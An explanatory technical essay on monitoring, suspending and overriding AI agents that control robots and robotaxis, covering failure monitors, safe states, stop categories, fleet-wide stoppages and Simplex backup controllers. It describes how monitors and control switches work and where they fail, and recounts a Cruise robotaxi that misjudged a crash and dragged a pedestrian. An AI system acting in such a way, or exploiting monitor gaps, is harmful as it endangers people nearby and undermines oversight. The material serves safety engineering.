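A correct forecast can offset part of the monitor's delay. If the monitor with the two-second delay predicted two seconds ahead that someone would step into the aisle, the robot would need only its 0.56 metres of braking distance once the person stepped in, instead of 3.56 metres. The forecast has to arrive while the robot is still in a recoverable state.

The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) checks the risk of failure both now and after the robot's proposed actions. A detector is trained on images from successful and failed runs to estimate the present risk from the current camera image. A second network takes the same image and the proposed actions, and predicts what the detector's internal summary of the scene will be after those actions. The detector scores this predicted summary, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the present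 or the predicted risk is too high.

The table gives results for OpenVLA, a robot model that failed in almost half of its simulated runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor catches and the share of successful runs that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%. FIPER is an earlier monitor that looks for unfamiliar images and uncertain actions. A missed failure counts as an alarm at the end of the run.

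| Monitor | First alarm in failed runs, on average | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReAP, present only | 45% of the way through | 74% |
| ReAP, forecast only | 41% | 76% |
| ReAP, either alarm | 33% | 77% |
| FIPER | 81% | 81% |

In a 30-second task, the combined monitor would warn 3.7 seconds earlier than checking only the present, but the forecast alone would gain only 1.3 seconds. For another robot model, π0, the forecast alone gained almost nothing, while the combination still gained about 2 seconds. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having two alarms instead of one. Liu and colleagues measured the alarm's timing from the start of the run and did not mark when each failure began, so the results don't show how much time the robot would have had to prevent the failure.

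An early alarm is little use if the monitor also raises it in successful runs. Diff-DAgger, another monitor in the π0 tests, gave its first alarm only 16% of the way through failed runs, far earlier than ReAP, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues account for this conflict by defining a good monitor as one that minimises the false-alarm rate plus a weighted detection time, where the weight depends on the hazard. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) favours fewer false alarms and instructs its vision-language monitor not to report a failure unless the robot is unlikely to finish in the time allowed. That makes sense for a slow household task, where the monitor could easily mistake slow progress for failure.

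Looking further ahead causes more false stops because small forecast errors grow with time. Suppose a monitor predicts where people near the warehouse robot will walk, and the typical sideways error (one standard deviation) grows by 30 centimetres for each second of the forecast. The robot must stop if the chance that someone will be in its path exceeds 1%. If the errors are normally distributed, it must stop for anyone predicted to be within 2.3 standard deviations of the path.

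The forecast must extend to the moment the robot would come to rest. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and 0.75 seconds of braking, that is 0.85 seconds ahead, and the robot must stop for anyone predicted to be within 0.6 metres of its path. With a delay of 2 seconds, the forecast must extend 2.75 seconds ahead, and the limit grows to 1.9 metres. In a narrow aisle, everyone would be within that limit, and about 99 in 100 stops for people near it would be false. Reducing the delay shortens the forecast needed and so reduces false stops.

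## What state is safe while the agent is suspended?

After a stop that comes in time, the equipment has to stay in the condition the stop left it in until someone fixes the fault or restores the agent's authority. That can take ten seconds or a weekend. Whether the condition is safe depends on the equipment, its surroundings and how long the suspension lasts.

The mixing tank shows all three. It holds 500 kilograms of water at 85 °C, and this batch has a limit of 90 °C. The agent has been setting the heater's power directly, and its last command was 10 kilowatts, half of what the heater can deliver. If the system suspends the agent and freezes that command, the heater stays on. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4.19 kilojoules, so the remaining 5 degrees take:

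`500 × 4.19 × 5 ≈ 10,500 kilojoules`

Heated at 10 kilowatts, the tank reaches its limit in about 17 minutes if no heat escapes, or about 22 minutes if it loses 2 kilowatts to the room. Freezing the command is therefore safe only if the suspension is short.

Keeping the last command would have been safe for much longer if the agent had chosen a setpoint of 85 °C instead of a heater power, because the controller would have held the tank at that temperature. Keeping the last command is a sensible rule only if a working lower-level controller adjusts the equipment to meet that command.

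Switching the heater off prevents overheating, but the tank then cools. Suppose the water carries a dissolved product that crystallises below 60 °C and blocks the outlet. With the same heat loss, the tank reaches 60 °C after about nine hours in a room at 20 °C, and after just under six hours in a yard at −10 °C. The heater can therefore safely stay off until the next shift arrives, but not from Friday evening to Monday morning.

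If the tank holds a reaction that gives off heat, cutting all its power could be the worst choice, because the cooling pump and stirrer would stop along with the heater. Even with the heater off, a reaction that releases 5 kilowatts would warm the tank from 85 to 90 °C in 35 minutes, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as it warms.

### Four kinds of safe state

Designers can cut the power, hold the machine's position under power, let it continue at reduced output, or move it to a safer place.

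| Safe state | What must still work | Suitable case | Unsafe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power off | Brakes or friction, if anything moves | A conveyor belt on level ground | A drone in the air |
| Position held under power | Motors, position sensors and a power supply | A robot arm pressing two parts together while the glue sets | An arm that has trapped someone's hand |
| Reduced output | A controller, its sensors and some actuators | A tank kept warm at 2 kilowatts | A pump that feeds a leaking pipe |
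| Safer place | Sensors, steering or valves, and a clear route | A robot that pulls out of an aisle into a bay | A vehicle with a person underneath it |

Cutting the power requires the fewest working parts, so it is the obvious choice when nobody knows what has failed. Moving to a safer place requires the most, and if the monitor suspended the agent because a camera had failed, a move that relies on that camera may be more dangerous than standing still. A backup controller usually has to take over if the equipment will run at reduced output or move.

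A suspension can also pass through several of these states. The tank's controller might hold the temperature at 85 °C, let it fall to 65 °C if nobody responds within an hour, and then drain the batch into a storage vessel before it crystallises. The designer has to set the times in advance, because the later steps need heat, battery charge or free space that may run out during the earlier ones.

### Three ways to stop a machine

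The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. They differ in when the actuators lose power.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power after it stops | Permitted as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The actuators keep power until they have brought the machine to rest | Off | Yes |
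| 2 | The actuators bring the machine to rest under control | On | No |

A category 0 stop can be abrupt or gradual, depending on the machine. Many robots have brakes that a spring closes as soon as the power goes. Such brakes might stop the warehouse robot so suddenly that its load topples. Without brakes, the robot would keep rolling. If friction slowed it by 0.2 metres per second every second, it would need 5.6 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second.

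In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the loaded robot at a rate the load can withstand. The robot stops within 0.75 metres, then the power goes off and the brakes lock. The stop takes one second and depends on the motors and their electronics, which may be the parts that failed. Designers therefore often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed time, even if the robot is still moving.

A category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, suits a short hold because the machine keeps its position and can continue at once. But a powered motor can move again if its controller fails or a stray command gets through. The standard requires an emergency stop to cut the power because the person who pressed it may then reach into the machine to free a colleague. For other stops that leave the power on, a separate safety device can monitor the machine's position and cut the power if it moves.

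### A gripped load, a drone and a walking robot

These categories work best for machines that stay where they are when the power goes. A robot arm with brakes stays in place, but the object in its gripper may fall. Suppose the arm is holding a pane of glass with suction cups, 2 metres above the floor. A category 0 stop locks the joints. If it also cuts power to the vacuum pump, air leaks in under the cups until the pane comes loose. The pane then falls for 0.6 seconds and hits the floor at more than 6 metres per second.

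One remedy is a non-return valve and a small vacuum tank, which keep the cups attached long enough for someone to clear the area. Another is to power the pump from a supply that the emergency stop does not cut. For other loads, the designer can use a gripper that a spring closes and a motor opens, which holds the load without power. Such a gripper would also hold a trapped finger, so it needs a manual release.

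A four-rotor drone has no safe state in the air without power. If its power is cut at a height of 30 metres, it hits the ground after about 2.5 seconds at roughly 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. Hovering is safe only while the battery lasts. If the battery has 8 minutes left, the flight home takes 4 and the operator wants 2 in reserve, the drone can hover for 2 minutes before it must turn back. Landing immediately uses less energy than flying home, but the drone may be above a road or a playground.

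A walking humanoid has both problems because it has to balance all the time. If it topples like a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second whatever it weighs, and it can strike anyone within 1.7 metres. A category 0 stop therefore creates a new hazard. A category 2 stop keeps the robot upright, but the standard does not allow it as an emergency stop, and the robot may still have to take a step to keep its balance.

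A category 1 stop is a better fit. The robot crouches or sits down under its own power, and then the power goes off. It keeps moving for a few seconds, so people nearby remain at risk during that time. It also needs balance control throughout, so the layer that handles balance has to keep running after the agent above it is suspended.

The usual safety standards for industrial robots are largely written for machines that are stable without power. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. It was still an early draft in 2025, so manufacturers could not yet show compliance with agreed rules on how such a robot should stop.

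A humanoid can still be dangerous after it falls over. A column in Mint describes one that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing. It collapsed onto its back and its limbs kept jerking, and technicians had to pin it down to switch it off. This is a single account in an opinion piece and gives no technical cause, but it suggests that a humanoid needs a power switch that people can reach while the robot is moving.

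### What has to keep running

Most safe states depend on some functions that continue after the agent has lost its authority:

- **Cooling** removes heat that a reaction or a hot machine still gives off. On the tank, the stirrer belongs here too, because still liquid passes its heat to the walls slowly.
- **Brakes** keep arms from dropping and vehicles from rolling. Brakes that a spring closes do this without power, though worn ones may slip.
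- **Balance** keeps a humanoid or a two-wheeled robot upright until it has sat down or reached a support.
- **Sensing** shows whether the state is still safe. A tank with its heater off needs a working thermometer to reveal that a reaction is warming it anyway.
- **Communication** tells people that the machine has stopped and lets them find out why. If a machine carries passengers, they need a way to speak to someone.

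All of these except spring-closed brakes need energy, so a suspension can last only as long as the battery or backup supply. They also must not depend on the component the suspension switches off. If the agent's computer also runs the cooling pump, isolating that computer stops the cooling.

### The minimal risk condition of a driverless car

SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls an automated car's safe state the *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car can reach it by stopping in its present lane or by making a longer drive to the roadside. A Level 3 system may rely on a person in the car to take over, but a Level 4 system, such as a driverless robotaxi, has to reach the condition by itself.

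In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that the definition sets no "floor", or minimum standard, for how safe the stopping place must be. He says that a car that pauses in a busy lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, is arguably a Level 3 vehicle. The definition also concerns crashes, but a parked car with a low risk of crashing can still do harm by blocking an ambulance.

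Three mass stoppages between December 2025 and July 2026 tested the idea that a stopped car is a safe car.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car requests confirmation from a remote employee before it goes, and stays stopped until the employee replies. The employee can advise the car but cannot drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

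This is a hold with a person in the loop, and it worked for most of the afternoon. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Then requests started arriving faster than the staff could answer them.

The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The timeline combines that account with Waymo's filing.

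| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance; a stopped Waymo car blocks it and delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
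| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later, one of them is still on hold |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Press accounts of nearly 1,600 stoppages are based on Waymo's filing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car, by the regulator's definition, could not continue without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, Waymo employees or emergency workers had to collect the car.

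The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 such retrievals in its report of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. It also writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that some cars stopped more than once.

The total overstates the failure in one respect, because it includes ordinary traffic delays and cars that were nowhere near a dark signal. It also counts a two-minute stop at the kerb the same as an hour-long stop across a junction. Waymo declined to disclose at the hearing how long each stop lasted.

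SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

### How the remote staff fell behind

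The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The number on duty that evening is not public, but even a small shortage can quickly cause long waits. If the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After 20 minutes it holds 200 requests, and a car that joins it will wait two minutes for an answer, long enough for the regulator to count a stoppage. After an hour the wait is six minutes, even though the staff are still answering requests at 91% of the rate they arrive.

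Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made matters worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the staff would have had to free certain cars first. A system that treats every car as an independent case cannot identify which ones.

The telephone line for emergency services also became overloaded. SFMTA counted 31 calls to it, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One city employee spent 53 minutes on the line. Calls are apparently long outside disasters too. Calls from the transport control centre to Waymo average about 20 minutes, according to Futurism, which cites city records reported by Fast Company.

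Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software had not failed and Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began. An earlier suspension would have put fewer cars in the queue. But suspending a ride service does not clear the streets. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

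*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about an outage, so cars no longer need to ask for help at each dark light. The company has also since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests. Telling the fleet about an outage should shorten the queue of requests, but it removes the check that each request provided. If that check sometimes caught a real danger, the cars will miss more hazards even as they make fewer false stops. Waymo has published no figures on how often the check caught one.

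### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The San Francisco cars were mostly waiting for permission. In Wuhan, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction". Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the first calls to police came at 8:57 p.m. A preliminary police investigation found that more than 100 cars had stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

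During Baidu's robotaxi outage in Wuhan, some cars stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, with traffic passing on both sides. A driver approaching at 80 kilometres an hour needs almost 70 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The passengers could open the doors, but many did not dare to get out. Some spent nearly two hours in their cars, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

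Police reported no injuries, but 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, mentions several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid the stopped cars. It adds that the emergency button and the back-seat telephone did not bring effective help. It attributes the stops to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which made each car carry out its minimal-risk stop where it was.

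Baidu has not confirmed this. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the company had published no cause by early September, although people in some outlying districts could order rides again from August.

If the explanation is right, the rule "stop when the connection is lost" worked as designed in every car. It was a poor rule for a fast road, because stopping in the lane was probably more dangerous than driving slowly to the next exit. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the car to handle the situation using its own systems when communication becomes unstable or remote help fails.

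### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

After the Independence Day fireworks, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio park. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow truck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), which reported no injuries. KQED counted more than 30 stuck in the show's only parking area, where they blocked other cars for hours.

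Waiting in traffic had used up the charge the cars needed to leave. To take invented but plausible figures, an electric car with 6 kilowatt-hours left can stand for two hours if its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts. It is an obstacle during that time but can still drive away. Once the battery runs out, it needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. A safe state for a robotaxi should therefore include a battery level at which the car leaves the queue or parks while it still can.

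One disabled car can also hold up others that still work. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo near the park with a line of other Waymos behind it, none of which drove around it. Human drivers behind them slowly realised that the line was not moving and overtook it car by car.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion. In a statement to Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*), it also blamed unplanned road closures. Both probably contributed, since human drivers were also stuck for hours. The evening did not test the changes Waymo made after December, because those concern dark traffic lights.

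### Why a safe stop for one car can be unsafe for a fleet

Engineers usually judge whether a stop is safe by what happens to one vehicle, assuming the others keep driving. Suppose each of 800 robotaxis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at any moment. If they get stuck independently, the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about 1 in 70 million. But a blackout, software error or network failure affects all 800 together, so they no longer get stuck independently and the calculation doesn't apply.

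If fifty cars stop at once, the same remote staff must respond to all of them, and the same few recovery crews may have to visit each one. Stopped cars can also block each other's way out. One car stopped on a two-lane street leaves room to pass, but a second beside it blocks the street.

Events that stop a whole fleet tend to happen when a city most needs clear roads. During the December blackout, SFMTA recorded about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and 58% more calls for the fire department. The agency wants the regulator to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Koopman gave the example of an earthquake, after which thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have also called for plans that assume lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

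A warehouse has the same problem on a smaller scale. If twenty robots depend on one radio network for permission to move, a failed transmitter stops all twenty wherever they are, including in the aisles that people use to get out. Each robot could instead store the position of the nearest free bay and use its own sensors to drive there at walking pace or slower. The bays need to hold all twenty robots at once, so their capacity shouldn't be based on how many robots stop on an average day.

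The designer also has to decide when the whole fleet should change state. In December, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking was a sensible safe state for the fleet, but Waymo gave the order after the streets had filled. A limit on how many cars may wait in one district, or on how long their requests may go unanswered, would trigger the same order earlier.

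### When stopping is still the right choice

Still, it is unwise for a machine to keep moving whenever it is unsure. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and stopping requires far less knowledge of the surroundings than driving does. Most stops are also easy to undo. Waymo's cars drove on after 96% of their stops. The police in Wuhan reported no injuries among passengers, even though the cars stopped in terrible places. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber's software had delayed braking.

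The strongest evidence for staying put comes from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but also hit her, and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7 miles an hour, adding to her injuries. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation, which The Frisc notes ended the company's 16 months of service in the city.

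It is often better for a vehicle to leave the traffic lane, which the stopped cars in Wuhan failed to do. But Cruise's car should have stayed in its lane, because it had not detected that a pedestrian was trapped beneath it. After any collision with a person, or any collision whose nature is unclear from the sensor data, a vehicle should stay still until someone has checked around and beneath it.

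For an ordinary doubt, such as a dark traffic light, the time limit matters most. Suppose that crossing without confirmation has a 1 in 50,000 chance of injuring someone, that confirmation would remove this risk, and that each minute stopped in the lane has a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing an injury, through a rear-end crash or a delayed ambulance. Waiting is then safer if the answer comes within ten minutes. If dozens of other cars have stopped nearby and the risk per minute is ten times as high, waiting is safer only if the answer comes within one minute.

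Nobody has measured these risks, so the numbers only illustrate the trade-off. Still, they show why a car that was right to stop may later need to move, and why the limit on how long it waits should shorten as the cars around it stop too. When the time runs out, the car can turn or back out of the flow of traffic and wait at the kerb, provided its own sensors work and the way is clear. That avoids both crossing the junction blind and blocking it.

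## How does a backup controller take over from the agent?

If a robotaxi is to leave a junction and wait at the kerb while its agent is suspended, another program has to drive it there. Control engineers often arrange this with the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has been able to prove safe, which here is the agent
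- a backup controller, simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the equipment within its limits
- a switch, which decides at short, regular intervals which controller's command goes to the actuators

The backup doesn't have to be good at the task. For many robots, a backup that can only brake is enough.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the unreliable controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a cockpit warning sounded and his instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The warning system and the instructor had also detected the dive, but neither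 could move the control surfaces.

### The recoverable set and the switching rule

The switch has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but nothing can prevent the crash.

The theory therefore distinguishes two sets of states. The *safe set* contains every state in which the equipment is within its limits at that moment. The *recoverable set* contains only the states from which the backup can keep it within those limits from then on. The car is in the safe set but not in the recoverable set. (Terms vary, and Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set".)

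*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set as the largest set of safe states that the equipment never leaves while the backup is in control. The set therefore depends on what the backup can do. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a pallet 0.6 metres away is too close to stop, but a backup that can steer as well as brake might still avoid the pallet. Such a backup would give the agent more freedom but would be harder to prove safe.

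The switch allows a command only if every state it may lead to before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over. If the equipment starts in a recoverable state, each allowed command keeps it in a recoverable state, so the backup can still take over at the next check.

This proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its commands, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they replace the agent with a newer model, as long as the equipment and the backup stay the same.

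### One command allowed, the next refused

Suppose the unloaded warehouse robot is 1.0 metre from a stationary obstacle and moving at 1.5 metres per second. The switch checks every 0.1 seconds. The brakes reduce the speed by 2 metres per second every second, and handing control to them takes 0.1 seconds, during which the robot keeps its speed. The agent asks to accelerate at 1 m/s²:

1. After 0.1 seconds, the robot would be moving at 1.6 metres per second. It would have covered 0.155 metres, leaving 0.845.
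2. By the stopping-distance formula, it would then need 1.6 × 0.1 + 1.6²/(2 × 2) = 0.80 metres to stop.
3. That is less than 0.845 metres, so the state is recoverable and the switch allows the command.

At the next check, the agent asks to accelerate again. This would bring the robot to 1.7 metres per second with 0.68 metres left before the obstacle, but it would need 0.89 metres to stop. The switch blocks the command, and the backup controller brakes. The robot stops 4.5 centimetres from the obstacle.

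Refusing the command without braking would not have been enough. If the robot had kept moving at 1.6 metres per second for another 0.1 seconds, it would have had 0.685 metres left but needed 0.80 metres to stop.

Phan and colleagues list three ways for a switch to make this prediction. It can simulate one step, as here. If the outcome is uncertain, it can calculate all the states the equipment might reach. Or the designers can work out in advance how much the state can change in one step, and shrink the recoverable set by that amount. The switch then only has to check whether the current state is in the smaller set. This check is quick, but the switch takes control from the agent earlier than necessary.

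### Checking the backup's plan at run time

Proving a backup safe in advance is fairly easy if it only brakes. It is much harder if the best available backup is itself a neural network or an optimisation program. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this proof by checking the backup's plans while the machine runs. Their design trusts neither controller. At every step:

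1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The backup produces a plan that starts with this command and ends in a condition the equipment can stay in.
3. A checker simulates the plan. If it is safe, the checker stores it in place of the old plan, and the equipment carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the equipment carries out the next command of the plan already stored.

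In the example above, the stored plan would be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, brake to a halt and stay there. The plan that starts with the second acceleration fails the check, so the robot carries out the rest of the stored plan and brakes.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the equipment stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. If the backup is bad at planning, it takes over from the agent more often, but the equipment stays safe. They also prove that the agent always keeps control if its commands are all recoverable and neither the backup nor the checker misses a safe plan.

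In one simulated test of the design, seven robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side. The backup produced a plan in which two of their paths crossed, and the checker rejected it and used the stored plan instead, which kept the robots apart. In another simulation, with twelve robots, the checker rejected ten plans. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart; the required minimum was 1.7.

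In the other tests, F-16s flew towards each other across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With Black-Box Simplex, the limit was 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

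With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much longer detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes and intervened only as much as the limit required.

These results depend on a favourable setting. The simulated aircraft apparently followed the same equations as the checker's predictions, so the tests could not reveal an error in those equations. The safe plans also need space. The robots' plans end with them driving apart in straight lines forever, but in a warehouse they would soon reach a wall. The aircraft start with a plan to circle forever, which is safe only until they run out of fuel.

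The check must also finish within the two seconds between decisions. The simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop. If the work grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, the laptop could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for fifteen aircraft in that time. A late check would keep the agent from regaining control, but it would not make the aircraft unsafe.

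### Changing a command as little as possible

With a simple Simplex switch, a command that is slightly too fast can trigger full emergency braking. A *safety filter* instead replaces the agent's command with the closest safe one. When the warehouse robot is moving at 1.6 m/s with 0.845 metres left, any command to brake at 1.3 m/s² or harder will leave it in a recoverable state. A filter would therefore brake at 1.3 m/s² rather than the backup's 2 m/s², which is better for a load that might topple.

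*Control barrier functions* are a standard way to calculate such limits. The designer chooses a function *h* of the equipment's state that is zero or positive when the state is recoverable and negative when it isn't. For the robot, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

`dh/dt ≥ −α·h`

Here, *dh/dt* is how fast the margin changes under the command, and *α* is a positive number that the designer sets. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. At zero it must not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

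The smaller *α* is, the earlier the filter intervenes. When the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second with 1.0 metre left, the margin is 0.29 metres. With *α* = 10 per second, the margin may shrink by up to 2.9 metres per second, and the filter allows the agent to accelerate at 1 m/s². With *α* = 2, the margin may shrink by only 0.58 metres per second, and the filter already makes the robot brake at 1.1 m/s².

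This filter never requires braking harder than the 2 m/s² that the brakes can deliver, because *h* accounts for their strength. If *h* were only the distance to the obstacle, the filter could require an impossible change of speed. Mehmood and colleagues warn that the optimisation in such a filter may have no solution at some step, and that the filter then gives no protection. In that case, Black-Box Simplex would still have its stored plan.

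A filter also leaves the agent in control near the edge of the recoverable set, which is unwise if the agent is malfunctioning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining the two methods, so that the system restricts individual bad actions and hands control to the backup after a more serious failure.

### Giving control back to the agent

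In the original Simplex design, the backup keeps control indefinitely after taking over, according to Phan and colleagues. This is safe but usually ends the task. If control instead returns to the agent as soon as its next command is acceptable, it may switch back and forth several times a second. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that rapid switching can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

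The condition for returning control therefore has to be stricter than the condition for taking it away. Phan and colleagues propose two such conditions. In the first, the switch simulates the agent's commands for a number of steps and returns control only if it would not have to intervene again. In the second, the switch waits until the equipment is well inside the recoverable set.

The agent, a small neural network, is retrained while the backup is in control. It continues to propose commands, which the system simulates but does not carry out. The training penalises commands that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

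One study compared training with penalties to a simpler method, which replaces each bad command with the backup's command and trains the network on that. The task was to balance a pole, and training lasted a million steps. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the networks trained on the backup's commands proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, while the networks trained with penalties never did. A gate that silently corrects an agent during training may therefore leave the agent dangerous once the gate is removed. However, the study tested only one small problem, and nobody could retrain a large language model in the few seconds a backup might be in control.

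Jäger and colleagues return control to the agent after a fixed time. Their example is a delivery robot that drives along a pavement and must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The agent is a neural network, and the backup steers towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path at no more than 0.5 metres per second. To estimate the recoverable set, they simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. When the backup started from a state they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path and took at most 12.45 seconds to return to it. The switch therefore leaves the backup in control for at least 12.45 seconds.

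They then ran each controller 30 times in simulation on a track with sharp corners. They had undertrained one of the networks on purpose.

| Controller | Farthest from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.375 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Undertrained network | 2.753 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Backup | 0.539 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.50 m/s |

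Neither network stayed within the 1-metre limit alone, but both did with Simplex. However, the backup alone was about as fast and stayed closer to the path, so the networks gave no benefit on this track. The 12.45-second wait probably explains much of this. At half a metre per second, the robot covers about 6 metres in that time, which is most of a straight section of 7.5 or 10 metres, and it soon reaches another corner. On a gently curving track, the switch hardly intervened, and the trained network with Simplex was 9% faster than the backup.

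The largest deviation, 0.936 metres, was also well above the 0.681 metres that the analysis had predicted. Jäger and colleagues explain that the analysis, despite more than a million simulations, had not covered such sharp turns, which a delivery robot makes at every street corner. The deviation stayed within the limit only because the limit was generous.

### Tests on a real pendulum and rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the design on two real machines. In both, the neural network ran in one virtual machine and the backup and monitor ran in another on the same chip. A small program called a hypervisor kept the two virtual machines apart. Only the protected one, which ran the backup and monitor, could operate the motors.

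One machine was a pendulum that has to balance upright on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup took over from the network when the index reached 1 and returned control only when it had fallen below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the backup took over, rebalanced it and returned control. The monitor also checked whether the network was missing its 4-millisecond deadlines. The slowest response took 3.98 milliseconds, so a miss was possible.

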